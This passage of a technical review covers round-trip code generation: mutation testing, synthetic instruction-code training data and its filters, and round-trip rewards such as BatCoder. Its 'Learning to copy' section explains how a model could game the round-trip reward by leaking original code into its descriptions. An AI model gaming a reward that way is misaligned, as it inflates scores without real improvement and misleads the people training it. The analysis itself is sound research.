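Errors in a round trip can be useful for mutation testing. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (July 2026), Hamidi, Richter and colleagues used the altered programs to choose tests. In one example, a function that formats comments adds a space before the text unless the text starts with one of a few characters, such as an exclamation mark or a colon. GPT-4o-mini's description didn't specify which punctuation marks count, and the regenerated function checked for a hyphen, an equals sign and an asterisk. A programmer who had misread the requirements could easily make the same mistake.

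They took 40 faulty functions from five Python projects and had GPT-4o-mini make ten new versions of each. For comparison, they made traditional mutants using fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. They then simulated a programmer who picks a mutant that the current tests don't detect, adds a test that detects it, and repeats, to see how soon this would lead to a test that also exposes the real bug.

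With four tests, the round-trip mutants exposed about 4.3 times as many bugs as the traditional ones. With 30 tests the ratio was 1.7, and with around 42 tests both exposed about 44% of the bugs. The round-trip mutants didn't improve beyond that, while the traditional ones reached 74.5% after about 60 tests. Many of the round-trip mutants failed the same tests as each other. Only about 20% of them had a distinct pattern of failures, compared with 38% of the traditional mutants.

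Asking for implementation details in the description revealed more bugs than asking only for the code's general purpose. Deliberately changing words in the description before regenerating the code made the results worse, partly because more of the resulting programs crashed. Hamidi and colleagues had expected this step to help.

In these experiments, GPT-4o-mini rarely preserved the behavior of real project code. With the more precise prompt, only 2% of the regenerated functions behaved like the original on every test, and with the general prompt 0.25% did. About 30% crashed with each prompt. The regenerator had no information about the other parts of the project that these functions depend on, so many of the failures probably have little to do with the descriptions.

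### A pull toward typical code

Researchers thus use almost the same procedure to remove bugs and to create them. Both can happen when the description omits a detail and the regenerator fills the gap with whatever is most common in such code. This repairs the program if the missing detail was a mistake, and introduces a fault if the detail was unusual but deliberate, like the choice of the lower middle value in the median example.

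The two effects may overlap in the mutation experiment. Hamidi and colleagues made their mutants from the faulty versions of the functions. When a round trip removed the bug, the test that exposes the bug also distinguished the mutant from the faulty version. Some of the early advantage of round-trip mutants could therefore come from accidental repairs, which the researchers didn't count separately.

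Research that doesn't involve round trips also suggests that models prefer common solutions. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different solutions a set contains. The score averaged 14.27 for the human solutions and 4.84 for the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the models had about twice as many attempts. The human solutions came from many people, but pooling all 24 models increased variety less than prompting a single model to vary its solutions. The models also tended to choose the approach more popular among people.

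The strength of this tendency depends on the model. *Mutation Without Variation* tested repeated rewriting and found that Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in 300 steps, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced a new one at almost every step. The tendency may also affect the wording of code more than the ideas behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that entries to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, had become more alike in syntax but not in approach. But those entries come from people who use AI tools, and people can choose an approach before asking a model for code.

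The explanation doesn't cover every failure. When a description omits the name of a private helper function, no typical answer exists, so the regenerator leaves the function out or invents a name, and the program fails. None of these studies directly shows that regenerated code is more typical than the original, either. One way to check would be to compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the two programs, and Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues propose a similar analysis as future work.

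### Edits carried between models and databases

A recent edit is a useful test of this idea because it makes a program differ slightly from the version a model might expect. In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti followed edits through linked pairs of files. Each pair had a class diagram, which lists a program's types of objects and their relationships, and the matching database schema. They edited the schema, had a model derive the class diagram from it, and had the same model derive the schema again from that diagram. The intermediate step is a formal file rather than a description, so it could in principle retain more detail.

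Applying ten kinds of edits to ten pairs of files gave 100 round trips for each of four models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Edit present in the diagram | Edit present in the final schema | Final schema loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 88 | 82 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75 | 70 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 74 | 68 | 65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55 | 46 | 70 |

Most of the lost edits had already disappeared by the first step. Across the four models, the final schema kept the edit in 37 of 40 cases when the edit deleted an attribute and in 33 of 40 when it split a class in two. It kept only 20 of 40 edits that renamed an attribute and 17 of 40 that changed how many objects a relationship allows. Dao and colleagues conclude that models handle small, local edits reliably and have trouble with larger reorganizations. Large edits did often come back with errors, and some of the paper's measures of whole-file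 accuracy fit that conclusion, but the survival counts show that some small edits were lost entirely.

In one example, the researchers had renamed a class from `DataNode` to `ElementNode`, but Qwen's files went back to `DataNode`. In another, they had limited a relationship to one object, but GPT-5 made it unlimited again. Both models seem to have returned to a more familiar version, but there are other possible explanations. Qwen may have copied the old name from a worked example in the prompt, which was about a similar list structure. GPT-5 may not have had the information it needed, because the edited schema as printed shows that each value belongs to one pair, but not that each pair has only one value.

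The second translation occasionally repaired an error from the first, which Dao and colleagues call self-healing. More often it carried the error over into a schema that loaded normally and looked fine. They found it hard to tell the two cases apart automatically.

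## Turning code into training pairs

To learn to write code on request, a model trains on pairs of requests and the code that answers them. Public repositories contain a lot of code but few clear requests, so researchers use models to help create the pairs. A model may write only the request, only the code, or, often, both.

The kind matters because fine-tuning usually treats the two sides differently. The model being trained (the student) reads the description as input and learns to reproduce only the code. Xing, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Instruct*, for example, gave the request's tokens a weight of zero in the training loss and the answer's tokens a weight of one. An error therefore has a different effect on each side, as the lower-median function shows:

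| A model wrote | Description | Code | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the description | "Return the median" | the original, which returns the lower middle value | working code for a request that usually means something else |
| Only the code | "Return the median, or the lower middle value for even lengths" | a new function that averages | to ignore part of a request |
| Both | "Return the median" | a new function that averages | a correct but ordinary answer |

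If a model writes only the description, for code that already exists, the method is back-translation applied to code. A wrong description pairs a request with a program that doesn't fulfill it, but the program is still one that somebody wrote for a purpose, though it may have bugs. If a model writes only the code, the student model learns to reproduce its mistakes, but the student can also learn from a teacher that writes better code than most repositories contain. If a model writes both, the description and the code can contain the same misunderstanding and still match, and there is no original program to compare them with.

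A recent example of the first kind comes from *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut sections out of Python files from GitHub and wrote an instruction for each one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then used 1,000 of these pairs as examples to generate many more. Pattern matching confirmed that each section was cut out accurately, but it can't be used to check whether the instruction describes that section.

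### Inverse-Instruct

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InverseCoder*, used descriptions to improve models without help from a stronger one. They worked with three open models from 2023 and early 2024, which they had already fine-tuned on instructions and code. Their method, Inverse-Instruct, has four steps:

1. Extract the code from each answer in the existing training set. Drop the surrounding prose and keep only the first block of code, since later blocks are usually tests or usage examples.
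2. Have the fine-tuned model write ten instructions for each piece of code. The prompt supplies different opening words, such as "Write a" or "Design a", to add variety.
3. Show the same model each instruction with the code, ask whether the code is a correct answer, and keep the instruction with the highest probability of "yes".
4. Fine-tune the original base model on the new pairs, then on the old ones.

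The score in the third step compares the model's raw scores for the two possible replies:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

For example, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a result of about 0.88. The method keeps the highest-scoring instruction for every piece of code, however low the score, so code with ten bad instructions still produces a training pair.

Wu and colleagues ended up with 90,363 new pairs. The table compares models trained on the old pairs alone with models trained on both sets. MultiPL-E here covers six languages other than Python, and DS-1000 covers data-science code.

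| Base model | HumanEval | MBPP | MultiPL-E | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 72.6% → 76.2% | 69.3% → 70.6% | 51.2% → 52.9% | 40.2% → 39.9% |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 76.8% → 79.9% | 73.5% → 74.6% | 55.1% → 56.9% | 42.1% → 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 77.4% → 79.9% | 77.8% → 78.6% | 61.2% → 62.6% | 42.2% → 44.2% |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, but the gains are small. On HumanEval they amount to four to six problems out of 164. Two of the paper's experiments show how much such scores can vary. When the 7B model wrote a single instruction per piece of code, the resulting student scored 75.6% on HumanEval. When the researchers instead picked one of the ten instructions at random, which should be equivalent, the student scored 72.6%. That difference is nearly as large as the method's whole gain for this model, so the agreement across models and benchmarks is better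 evidence than any single score. The difference also makes it unclear how much the model's choice of its best instruction contributed.

The order of training mattered more. The 7B model scored 76.2% when trained on the new pairs first and the old ones second. Mixing the two sets gave 72.6%, the same as leaving out the new pairs, and training on the new pairs last lowered the score to 64.0%. The new pairs evidently helped only as preparation for better data.

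Wu and colleagues also had the model write new code for its new instructions, which moves its errors into the code that the student learns to reproduce. As expected, scores fell, from 76.2% to 73.2% on HumanEval and from 70.6% to 67.7% on MBPP, although the differences are again close to the noise.

GPT-4 wrote the about 110,000 pairs in the original training set, evol-codealpaca-v1, including all the code, and the smaller model wrote only the new descriptions. The paper calls the method self-improvement, but the smaller model was still learning from code written by a much stronger model.

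### Is describing code easier than writing it?

Inverse-Instruct is based on the assumption that models describe code better than they write it. Wu and colleagues tested this on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Two fine-tuned models wrote code from the benchmark's descriptions, and their code passed the tests on 62.4% and 70.2% of the problems. The same models also described the reference solutions, and code that GPT-4 wrote from those descriptions passed on 74.3% and 79.0%. When people wrote the code from the models' descriptions for a sample of 30 problems, it passed on 86.7% and 80.0%.

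This comparison favors describing code over writing it, for several reasons. GPT-4 was a much better programmer than the models under test, and it could guess details that a description left out. The researchers also removed problems for which GPT-4 gave no executable code. Finally, some of MBPP's descriptions are vague, while a model that describes a finished program can see exactly what the program does. Chen and colleagues' hand-grading of Codex's docstrings had suggested the opposite result, but their standard was stricter than what a good model needs to regenerate the code. Inverse-Instruct can work whichever task models do better, because it only needs the descriptions to be good enough for training.

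Wu and colleagues also measured self-consistency on MBPP, in much the same way as IdentityChain does for one round trip. If M stands for writing code, M⁻¹ for describing it and x for the problem, a model passes when both programs give the same outputs:

M(M⁻¹(M(x))) = M(x)

Inverse-Instruct raised the pass rate from 69.0% to 76.0% for the model based on CodeLlama and from 76.1% to 80.4% for the one based on DeepSeek-Coder. The paper suggests that the method works by narrowing the gap between describing code and writing it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the increase is that the student was trained to write code from about 90,000 descriptions in its predecessor's style, and the test also requires writing code from a model's description.

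### Snippets as inspiration

OSS-Instruct, from *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also starts from code but produces the third kind of pair. The method takes 1 to 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 open-source files and shows each snippet to GPT-3.5, which writes a new programming problem inspired by the snippet and a solution in the same reply. In one example, the snippet is a single shell command that runs a script called `makeErrorFile.py`. The problem asks for a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset, and the solution is new code.

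In OSS-Instruct, the original snippet doesn't appear in the training pair, so the student never trains on it. A round trip from the problem back to the snippet would make no sense, because the problem was never meant to describe the snippet. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), for instance, describes OSS-Instruct as giving a model snippets and asking for the corresponding instruction, which would make the original code the answer.

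Wei and colleagues filtered the pairs lightly, removing duplicates and anything that overlapped with benchmarks. They kept noisy examples, such as incomplete solutions, because they thought a model could still learn from them. About 75,000 pairs remained. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-Python 7B on these pairs raised its score on HumanEval from 37.8% to 60.4% and on MBPP from 57.6% to 64.2%.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether human-written pairs worked as well. From the same collection of code, they extracted 75,000 functions with their comments and trained the model to write each function from its signature and comment. On HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests), the score stayed at 34.1%, compared with 55.5% for OSS-Instruct. On other programming languages, it fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. They attribute this to noise and inconsistency in the comments. That is plausible, but the experiment changed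 both the descriptions and the code. GPT-3.5's solutions may also have been easier to learn from than functions taken out of a larger project.

A student trained on 20,000 pairs written by the open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 55.5% on HumanEval+, compared with Mixtral's own 39.6%, so copying a stronger teacher doesn't explain the whole gain either. The researchers suggest that the snippets helped the teacher write better solutions, and that training brought out abilities the student already had.

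Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) scaled up the approach in *CodeAlchemy*, producing a final set of 22 million pairs, nearly 300 times as many as OSS-Instruct. They gave the open model gpt-oss-20b Python files and templates for five types of problem, such as basic programming and predicting a program's output. They ran the results in a sandbox, which eliminated about 28%, and translated some of the problems into six other languages.

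### Infinite-Instruct

Infinite-Instruct extends OSS-Instruct in two directions. In one, called "reverse construction", GPT-4o designs a problem inspired by 5 to 20 lines of code from the Magicoder dataset, which GPT-3.5 wrote. Despite the name, the snippet is not the solution, because the prompt forbids using it directly and GPT-4o writes the solution too. GPT-4o then makes the problems harder, for example by adding constraints, and rewords them because too many begin with phrases like "Please help me write a".

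The second direction, "backfeeding", needs no snippet. GPT-4o extracts keywords for tasks and instructions from the first set of problems, and the researchers add technical terms from tutorials and documentation. The model links related keywords in a graph and writes new problems from the linked groups. GPT-4o rates every problem three times on qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the pipeline discards those that average below 6. Finally, static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, remove about 10% of the answers for faults such as bad indentation.

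Xing and colleagues report average improvements of 21.70% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 36.95% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These improvements are for pairs answered by GPT-4o, relative to the original OSS-Instruct pairs, which GPT-3.5 had answered. In a fairer comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o answer the OSS-Instruct problems again, and the improvements fell to 11.92% and 2.59%.

A better teacher accounts for most of the headline gain, and much of the rest is on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests. On the six coding benchmarks, the 7B model averages 55.8 with the old problems and new answers, and 58.3 with the full filtered Infinite-Instruct data. The 32B model averages 66.4 and 66.2, respectively. The new problems therefore helped the smaller model a little with coding and the larger one not at all, even though the new dataset was more than twice as large.

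The size of the dataset is also unclear. The method as described leaves 10,000 problems of each type after filtering, but the experiments use 100,000 of each.

### A round trip as a filter

QiMeng-CodeV-R1, the Verilog project by Zhu and colleagues from 2025, uses actual round trips to decide which pairs to keep. Good examples are scarce in hardware design because companies rarely publish their circuits. The pipeline has five stages:

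1. DeepSeek-V3 describes Verilog code from GitHub, producing about 150,000 pairs.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes new code from each description and records its reasoning.
3. A filter removes problems that either of two smaller Qwen models can solve in five attempts, along with originals that can't be turned into a circuit and anything too similar to the benchmarks. The remaining 87,000 descriptions, with R1's reasoning and code, are used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.
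4. An automatic test compares R1's code with the original. If the two circuits behave alike, the description and the original code form a pair for reinforcement learning.
5. A last filter drops problems that the fine-tuned model already solves in all five of its attempts. About 3,100 pairs remain for reinforcement learning.

In the pipeline's third stage, models write both the code and the description in each training pair, and the pairs haven't yet passed a round trip. In the fourth stage, a model writes only the description, and the original code is the reference answer. The theorem about perfect round trips concerns the fourth stage.

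Most of the reduction to 3,100 pairs comes from the difficulty filters, so 3,100 is not the number of successful round trips. When Zhu and colleagues put back the problems that the Qwen models could sometimes solve, the set grew to 16,000 pairs, which still excluded problems that the fine-tuned model always solved.

The empty module `div_unsigned`, which DeepSeek-V3 described as a working divider, shows why the fourth stage is needed. R1 would presumably write a real divider from that description. No working divider behaves like an empty module, so the Qwen models couldn't match the original either, and this bad pair would count as a hard problem under the difficulty filter. The description and R1's divider fit each other, so they could still make a good example for fine-tuning. But the comparison with the original should fail, which would keep the pair out of reinforcement learning, where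 a correct divider would earn no reward. Zhu and colleagues present the module as an example of low-quality data and don't report its test result.

The pipeline can also discard a good pair. One of the worked examples in the describer's prompt is a phone circuit with two lines of logic. During a call, it switches on the motor if vibrate mode is on and the ringer if vibrate mode is off. A description of this circuit should easily pass the round-trip check, but the small Qwen models could probably solve it, so the pipeline would discard it as too easy.

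The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in three Verilog benchmarks.

| Model | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting model | 31.3% | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| After fine-tuning on 87,000 examples | 65.2% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on 3,100 | 68.8% | 72.9% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 77.5% | 64.8% | 64.7% |

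The final model beat its much larger teacher on both versions of RTLLM. However, between 62% and 90% of the improvement came from fine-tuning, before the round-trip filter had removed anything. Reinforcement learning helped much more on RTLLM than on VerilogEval. The 3,100 problems resemble RTLLM more closely, and about 29% of VerilogEval's problems use tables or diagrams, which the model handled poorly.

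It is harder to say how much the filter itself contributed. Zhu and colleagues trained another model on 14,000 problems that hadn't passed the round-trip check, using R1's code as the reference answer. Its reward stayed clearly lower throughout training, and they conclude that correct reference code is critical. But the two models trained on different problems, so the lower reward could also mean that the unfiltered problems were harder. They report training rewards for this comparison but not benchmark scores, which would have been a better test.

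### What each filter lets through

Filters differ in cost and in the mistakes they miss.

| Filter | Work for each pair | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's judgment | reading the pair and giving a score | obvious mismatches | mistakes the model itself would make |
| Static checks | inspecting the code, without a model | invalid code | valid code that does the wrong thing |
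| Running the code | a sandbox, libraries and usually tests | crashes and failed tests | anything the tests don't cover |
| A full round trip | writing a second program and comparing the two | descriptions that don't lead back to the code | copied code, shared misreadings and lucky guesses |

A model can easily filter training pairs at any scale, but how well the filter works depends on what the model judges. Gupta and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b to generate 265 million pairs of developer requests and answers, and kept 62 million based on the same model's scores. The model scored the requests, not the answers, so a good request with a wrong answer could pass.

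Some checks use the idea of a round trip without generating any code. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model sees only an answer, guesses the question, and then decides whether its guess and the real question address the same problem. This should catch an answer to a completely different question, but it could easily miss the difference between "return the median" and "return the lower middle value", since the model is prompted to compare the core topic and key elements.

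Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, found a cheaper version that doesn't even generate the question. They measure how much an answer A helps a model predict its question Q:

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

RMI stands for reverse mutual information, and PPL is perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. If a question has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 5 once the model has seen the answer, RMI is log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39. To avoid favoring difficult questions, Lei and colleagues compare each pair only with others whose questions are about equally predictable.

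A low value suggests that the answer has little to do with the question. A very high value is also a bad sign. One question in their data asks for code to "convert a gritty sulla matrix", and the answer repeats this meaningless phrase, which makes the question easy to recover. Code is similarly easy to regenerate from a description that copies it.

They tested this on about 310,000 model-written pairs by training DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on different quarters of the data:

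| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.1% | 71.7% |
| Quarter with the highest RMI | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| A middle quarter | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Quarter with the lowest RMI | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| A random quarter | 73.8% | 68.5% |

The middle quarter nearly matched the full set. The final version of QAQ, which selects pairs that a strong model ranks higher than a weak model does, got the same two scores as the middle quarter. Its lead over random selection on HumanEval is only six problems, so the bottom quarter's low MBPP score is stronger evidence that mismatched pairs hurt performance.

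Static checks require even fewer resources, but their benefit is inconsistent. Xing and colleagues trained each of their two models on each of their two types of data, with and without this filter. With the filter, the average score across the coding benchmarks rose by 3 points in one of the four comparisons and changed by about 0.3 points or less in the other three. They acknowledge that static analysis can't fully detect faults in a program's logic.

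In *PrivCode++* (2026), which generates code while limiting what it reveals about private training examples, running the code removed more samples than a partial round trip did. The execution filter removed 34.38% of the samples because the code failed to compile or run. A stronger model then described the remaining code, and the round-trip filter removed another 5.91% whose descriptions didn't match the original instructions.

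The second filter can be more useful than those figures suggest, depending on the generator. For one of the older methods in the comparison, the execution check removed 57.18% and the description check another 18.46%. If both percentages refer to the full set, about 43% of the code that ran didn't match its instruction. The description check relies on a model's judgment, so these numbers include that model's errors.

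Tests can catch a wrong answer that runs without crashing, if they reflect the request. If the same model wrote the solution and the tests, both may rest on the same misreading of the request. Some projects therefore combine filters. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) filtered OpenCodeInstruct, a large open dataset, keeping only pairs that passed all their unit tests and that a model scored highly for following the request, correct logic and handling of unusual inputs. Removing duplicates left about 500,000 pairs.

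A full round trip tests the description against code that the regenerator wasn't given. Most of the computation goes into writing the second program. Zhu and colleagues' test system checks 15 circuits per second, so comparing 87,000 pairs would take little more than an hour and a half. Before that, R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, had to generate reasoning and code for each description. They needed R1's answers for fine-tuning anyway, so the filter added little computation. A project that wanted only the descriptions would have to generate all that code just to check them.

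Round trips also discard good descriptions when the regenerator can't write the code. This makes the surviving pairs easier on average and can reduce their variety. Adding a difficulty filter, as Zhu and colleagues did, removes many of the easiest pairs but can't recover the ones that were too hard for R1. OSS-Instruct and its successors have no original code to return to. A round trip could start from the model's own solution, but it would test only whether the solution and its description agree, and both could still be wrong about what the problem asks.

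## Using the round trip as a training reward

Zhu and colleagues used round trips before reinforcement learning to decide which pairs to train on. A model can also make round trips throughout its training and receive a reward for each one, as in *BatCoder*, a February 2026 method for code by Xu and colleagues. It needs only code, without human-written descriptions, tests or a stronger teacher model.

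Earlier systems mostly rewarded the two directions in different ways. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 studies from 2018 to 2025. Models that write code were usually rewarded for passing tests, while models that describe code were rewarded for sharing words with a human reference. The system in their review most similar to a round-trip reward is CoaCor (2019), which rewarded a description if a search model could use it to find the original code. BatCoder is more demanding because a model has to regenerate the code from the description.

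### How BatCoder trains a model

Xu and colleagues started from two general-purpose models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took functions from a public collection of code in several languages and threw away the docstrings. For each function, training goes through five steps:

1. The model writes eight descriptions.
2. A filter checks the layout of each description and cuts off any text after the required parts. Descriptions that lack a required part earn nothing and go no further.
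3. The same model writes one program from each remaining description.
4. The graph measure by Lu and colleagues scores how similar that program is to the original, from 0 to 1.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both tasks.

The descriptions contain more than prose. The prompt asks for any imports, the function's opening line, an explanation and at least one example of an input and its output. For the lower-median function, a good description might be:

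```python
def median(values: list) -> float:
    """Return the middle value of the list.
    >>> median([1, 2, 3, 4])
    2
    """
```

The explanation alone is ambiguous, but the example shows that the function returns the lower middle value. The model has to work out the example's output without running the code, and BatCoder doesn't check it.

If c is the original function, c′ the regenerated one and S the graph measure, the two rewards are:

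reward for the code = S(c, c′)

reward for the description = S(c, c′) × F

F is 1 if the description fits the layout exactly, 0.5 if the filter had to cut extra text from the end, and 0 if the description is unusable. If S is 0.8, the code gets a reward of 0.8, and the description gets 0.8 if it fits the layout exactly or 0.4 if the filter had to cut text.

BatCoder then compares each reward with recent rewards for the same task. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

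advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward of 0.8 gives an advantage of +2 and a reward of 0.4 gives −2. A single superfluous line can therefore make training strongly discourage a description it would otherwise have strongly encouraged.

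Since the mean covers many functions, all eight descriptions of an easy function can have a positive advantage, including the poor ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative, avoids this by comparing each output only with others for the same input.

BatCoder trains the model on its own regenerated programs and uses the original code only to determine how much weight each one gets. Fine-tuning on back-translated pairs, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce the original code.

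### What the graph measure rewards

The training functions come without tests, so Xu and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't run the code. The graph measure also gives partial credit, which matters when a model is weak. If only programs that pass every test earn a reward, a model that never writes one has nothing to learn from. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which is about programming languages with little training data, addresses this by fine-tuning the model on a language's syntax before reinforcement learning.

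The drawback is that programs with a similar structure get partial credit even if they behave differently. Suppose the regenerated median function returns the upper middle value because of a small indexing error. If the two graphs have 40 nodes and edges in total and the change takes three edits, the score is 1 − 3/40, or about 0.93. A call to `statistics.median_low` would be correct but score much lower, because its graph has little in common with the original.

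Lu and colleagues found only a tiny difference between the scores of correct and incorrect programs, and they didn't test Ruby or Go, two of the languages for which BatCoder reports results. A weak signal can still be useful when training averages it over thousands of programs, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias toward familiar structure. Masud and colleagues recommend using similarity only to supplement test results where tests are available. The 2023 system PPOCoder did this by adding structural similarity to rewards from running the code.

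### Gains on the benchmarks

The table gives pass@1 before and after BatCoder training.

| Benchmark | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8% → 76.2% | 81.7% → 83.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 68.3% → 71.3% | 73.2% → 76.8% |
| MBPP | 73.0% → 75.9% | 78.6% → 81.0% |
| MBPP+ | 62.2% → 66.4% | 68.0% → 69.3% |
| MultiPL-E, Ruby | 0.0% → 10.6% | 3.1% → 13.0% |
| MultiPL-E, Go | 33.8% → 37.7% | 34.4% → 39.0% |

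All twelve scores rose. The Python gains are small. On HumanEval, the 3B model solved four more problems and the 7B model solved three more. Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much these scores would vary by chance. The rise across all twelve scores is better evidence than any single gain, but the plus versions reuse the same problems, so they add less evidence than separate benchmarks would.

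The paper also reports that its trained 7B model beat the 33B DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct on HumanEval, but the 7B model had already done so before this training, with 81.7% against 81.1%.

### The zero in Ruby

The gains are largest in Ruby, where Xu and colleagues also compared ways of training the 3B model. Each of their percentages corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 161.

| Training | Ruby pass@1 | Problems solved |
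|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own descriptions, paired with the original code | 6.2% | 10 |
| Round-trip reward for the code only | 1.9% | 3 |
| Round-trip reward for the code and the descriptions | 10.6% | 17 |

A score of zero is strange for a model that solves 73.8% of HumanEval in Python and 33.8% of the translated problems in Go. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen little Ruby in training. The format of its answers could also explain the score. In the benchmark, the model has to continue a function from its opening line. A model trained for chat might repeat the whole function, add an explanation or leave out the final `end`, and any of these could make a correct solution fail.

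BatCoder's training gives the model practice with this format. Its Ruby descriptions must end with the function's opening line and the next line's indentation, and the model then writes the rest of the function. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning where to start and stop.

But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model rewarded only for code practiced the same format and still solved only three problems. Even the full method left the 3B model far below its score in Go. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the failed programs had invalid syntax and how many gave wrong answers, or how the original model does with a few solved examples in its prompt. Either result would help show how much of the gain came from format. The jump from zero shows that the model got better at this benchmark, but it's weak evidence of how much Ruby it learned.

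The comparison with fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning used descriptions from the untrained model. The full BatCoder method solved seven more problems, but that advantage could come from reinforcement learning itself or from its improved descriptions. Fine-tuning a fresh model on descriptions from the finished BatCoder model would help separate the two.

### Learning to copy

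The copying that Allamanis and colleagues foresaw in models trained on round-trip correctness can develop without intent to cheat. Suppose one of the eight descriptions includes a line of the original code. The regenerator copies that line, the new program matches the original more closely, and the description gets a higher reward. Training then makes such descriptions more likely. Over many updates, descriptions could go from mentioning variable names to listing the steps in order, then to containing most of the code.

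BatCoder has one partial safeguard, a filter that cuts off everything after the closing quotation marks of a Python description, or after the function's opening line in Ruby and Go. A model that pasted the function's body there would lose the body and half of its reward. But the filter only checks the layout, so code inside the explanation can get through. For example, "Sort the values and return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]" would pass if the rest of the description were laid out correctly.

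The prompts don't forbid code in the explanation either. Unlike SynthesisRTC, BatCoder allows long descriptions, up to 1,500 tokens, with no penalty for length. That is enough to hold many complete functions. Xu and colleagues list limitations in the training settings and the choice of reward, but they don't mention copying.

BatCoder's training formula includes the standard penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Xu and colleagues set its weight to zero because it had held back learning too much. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original's, and it is subtracted from what training tries to maximize. The learning rate was low, so the model may not have moved far even without the penalty.

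Their case study shows one description that the model wrote after training. The original code is a Ruby helper that visits a website's login page, fills in an email address and password, and clicks a button. The description lists these steps in order and includes `new_user_session_path`, an identifier from the function's body. It omits the names of the form and its fields, so it is a close paraphrase rather than a copy. The example that each description must include has no real output here and only repeats the steps in words, yet the description passed the filter.

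Xu and colleagues consider this description better than the one from before training, which they call coarse and generic. They may well be right, but they give no other measurement of description quality. They show that the average reward for descriptions rose during training, but this could have happened because descriptions became more accurate, contained more code, or fit the layout better. Raising F from 0.5 to 1 doubles a description's reward even if what it says about the function stays the same.

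A separate reward for readable prose could discourage copying. *ROSUM-MCTS* (2026), which summarizes hardware code, chooses among candidate summaries using a combined reward for fluency, coverage of the code's parts and functional correctness.

### Rewarding the original input in chemistry

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, had to deal with copying in chemistry language models. These models can translate both ways between molecules and descriptions, and between a reaction's starting materials and its products. Working backward from a product to its starting materials is called retrosynthesis. The models read and write molecules as strings of characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

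They train one direction at a time and use a frozen copy of the starting model for the return trip. The frozen copy doesn't generate anything. It only calculates how likely the original input x would be, given the trained model's output y:

reward = (1/L) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y) + α · F(y)

L is the number of tokens in x, and the first part of the formula is the average log-probability of those tokens. If a clearer output raises the frozen model's probability for every token from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rises from −0.69 to −0.11. F(y) is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise.

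Kong and colleagues set the weight α from the lowest average in an early set of training steps. If that average is −5, α is 5, so a valid output with the lowest average gets a total of 0, and an invalid one can't get more than 0. They say this guarantees that a valid output scores higher than an invalid one, but the guarantee fails if a valid output's average later falls below the early minimum.

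Xia, He and colleagues used much the same kind of reward for translation in 2016. It is faster to compute because the model doesn't have to generate the reconstruction. Training took 5 hours and 37 minutes, compared with 9 hours and 14 minutes for a similar method that does. For code, however, this reward would favor descriptions that help predict the original's exact text, including its variable names, over descriptions that lead to an equivalent but differently written program.

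The improvements in chemistry varied a lot. ChemDFM, one of the two main models, predicted a product and then worked backward to the exact starting materials in 82.1% of cases, up from 54.7%. On another dataset, its accuracy at predicting products rose only from 55.9% to 60.1%, so a large gain in consistency can come with a small gain in accuracy. Its descriptions of molecules improved more. Their overlap with human descriptions, measured by BLEU on one- and two-word sequences, rose from 0.286 to 0.447. BatCoder has no comparable result for descriptions of code.

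### Copying a molecule

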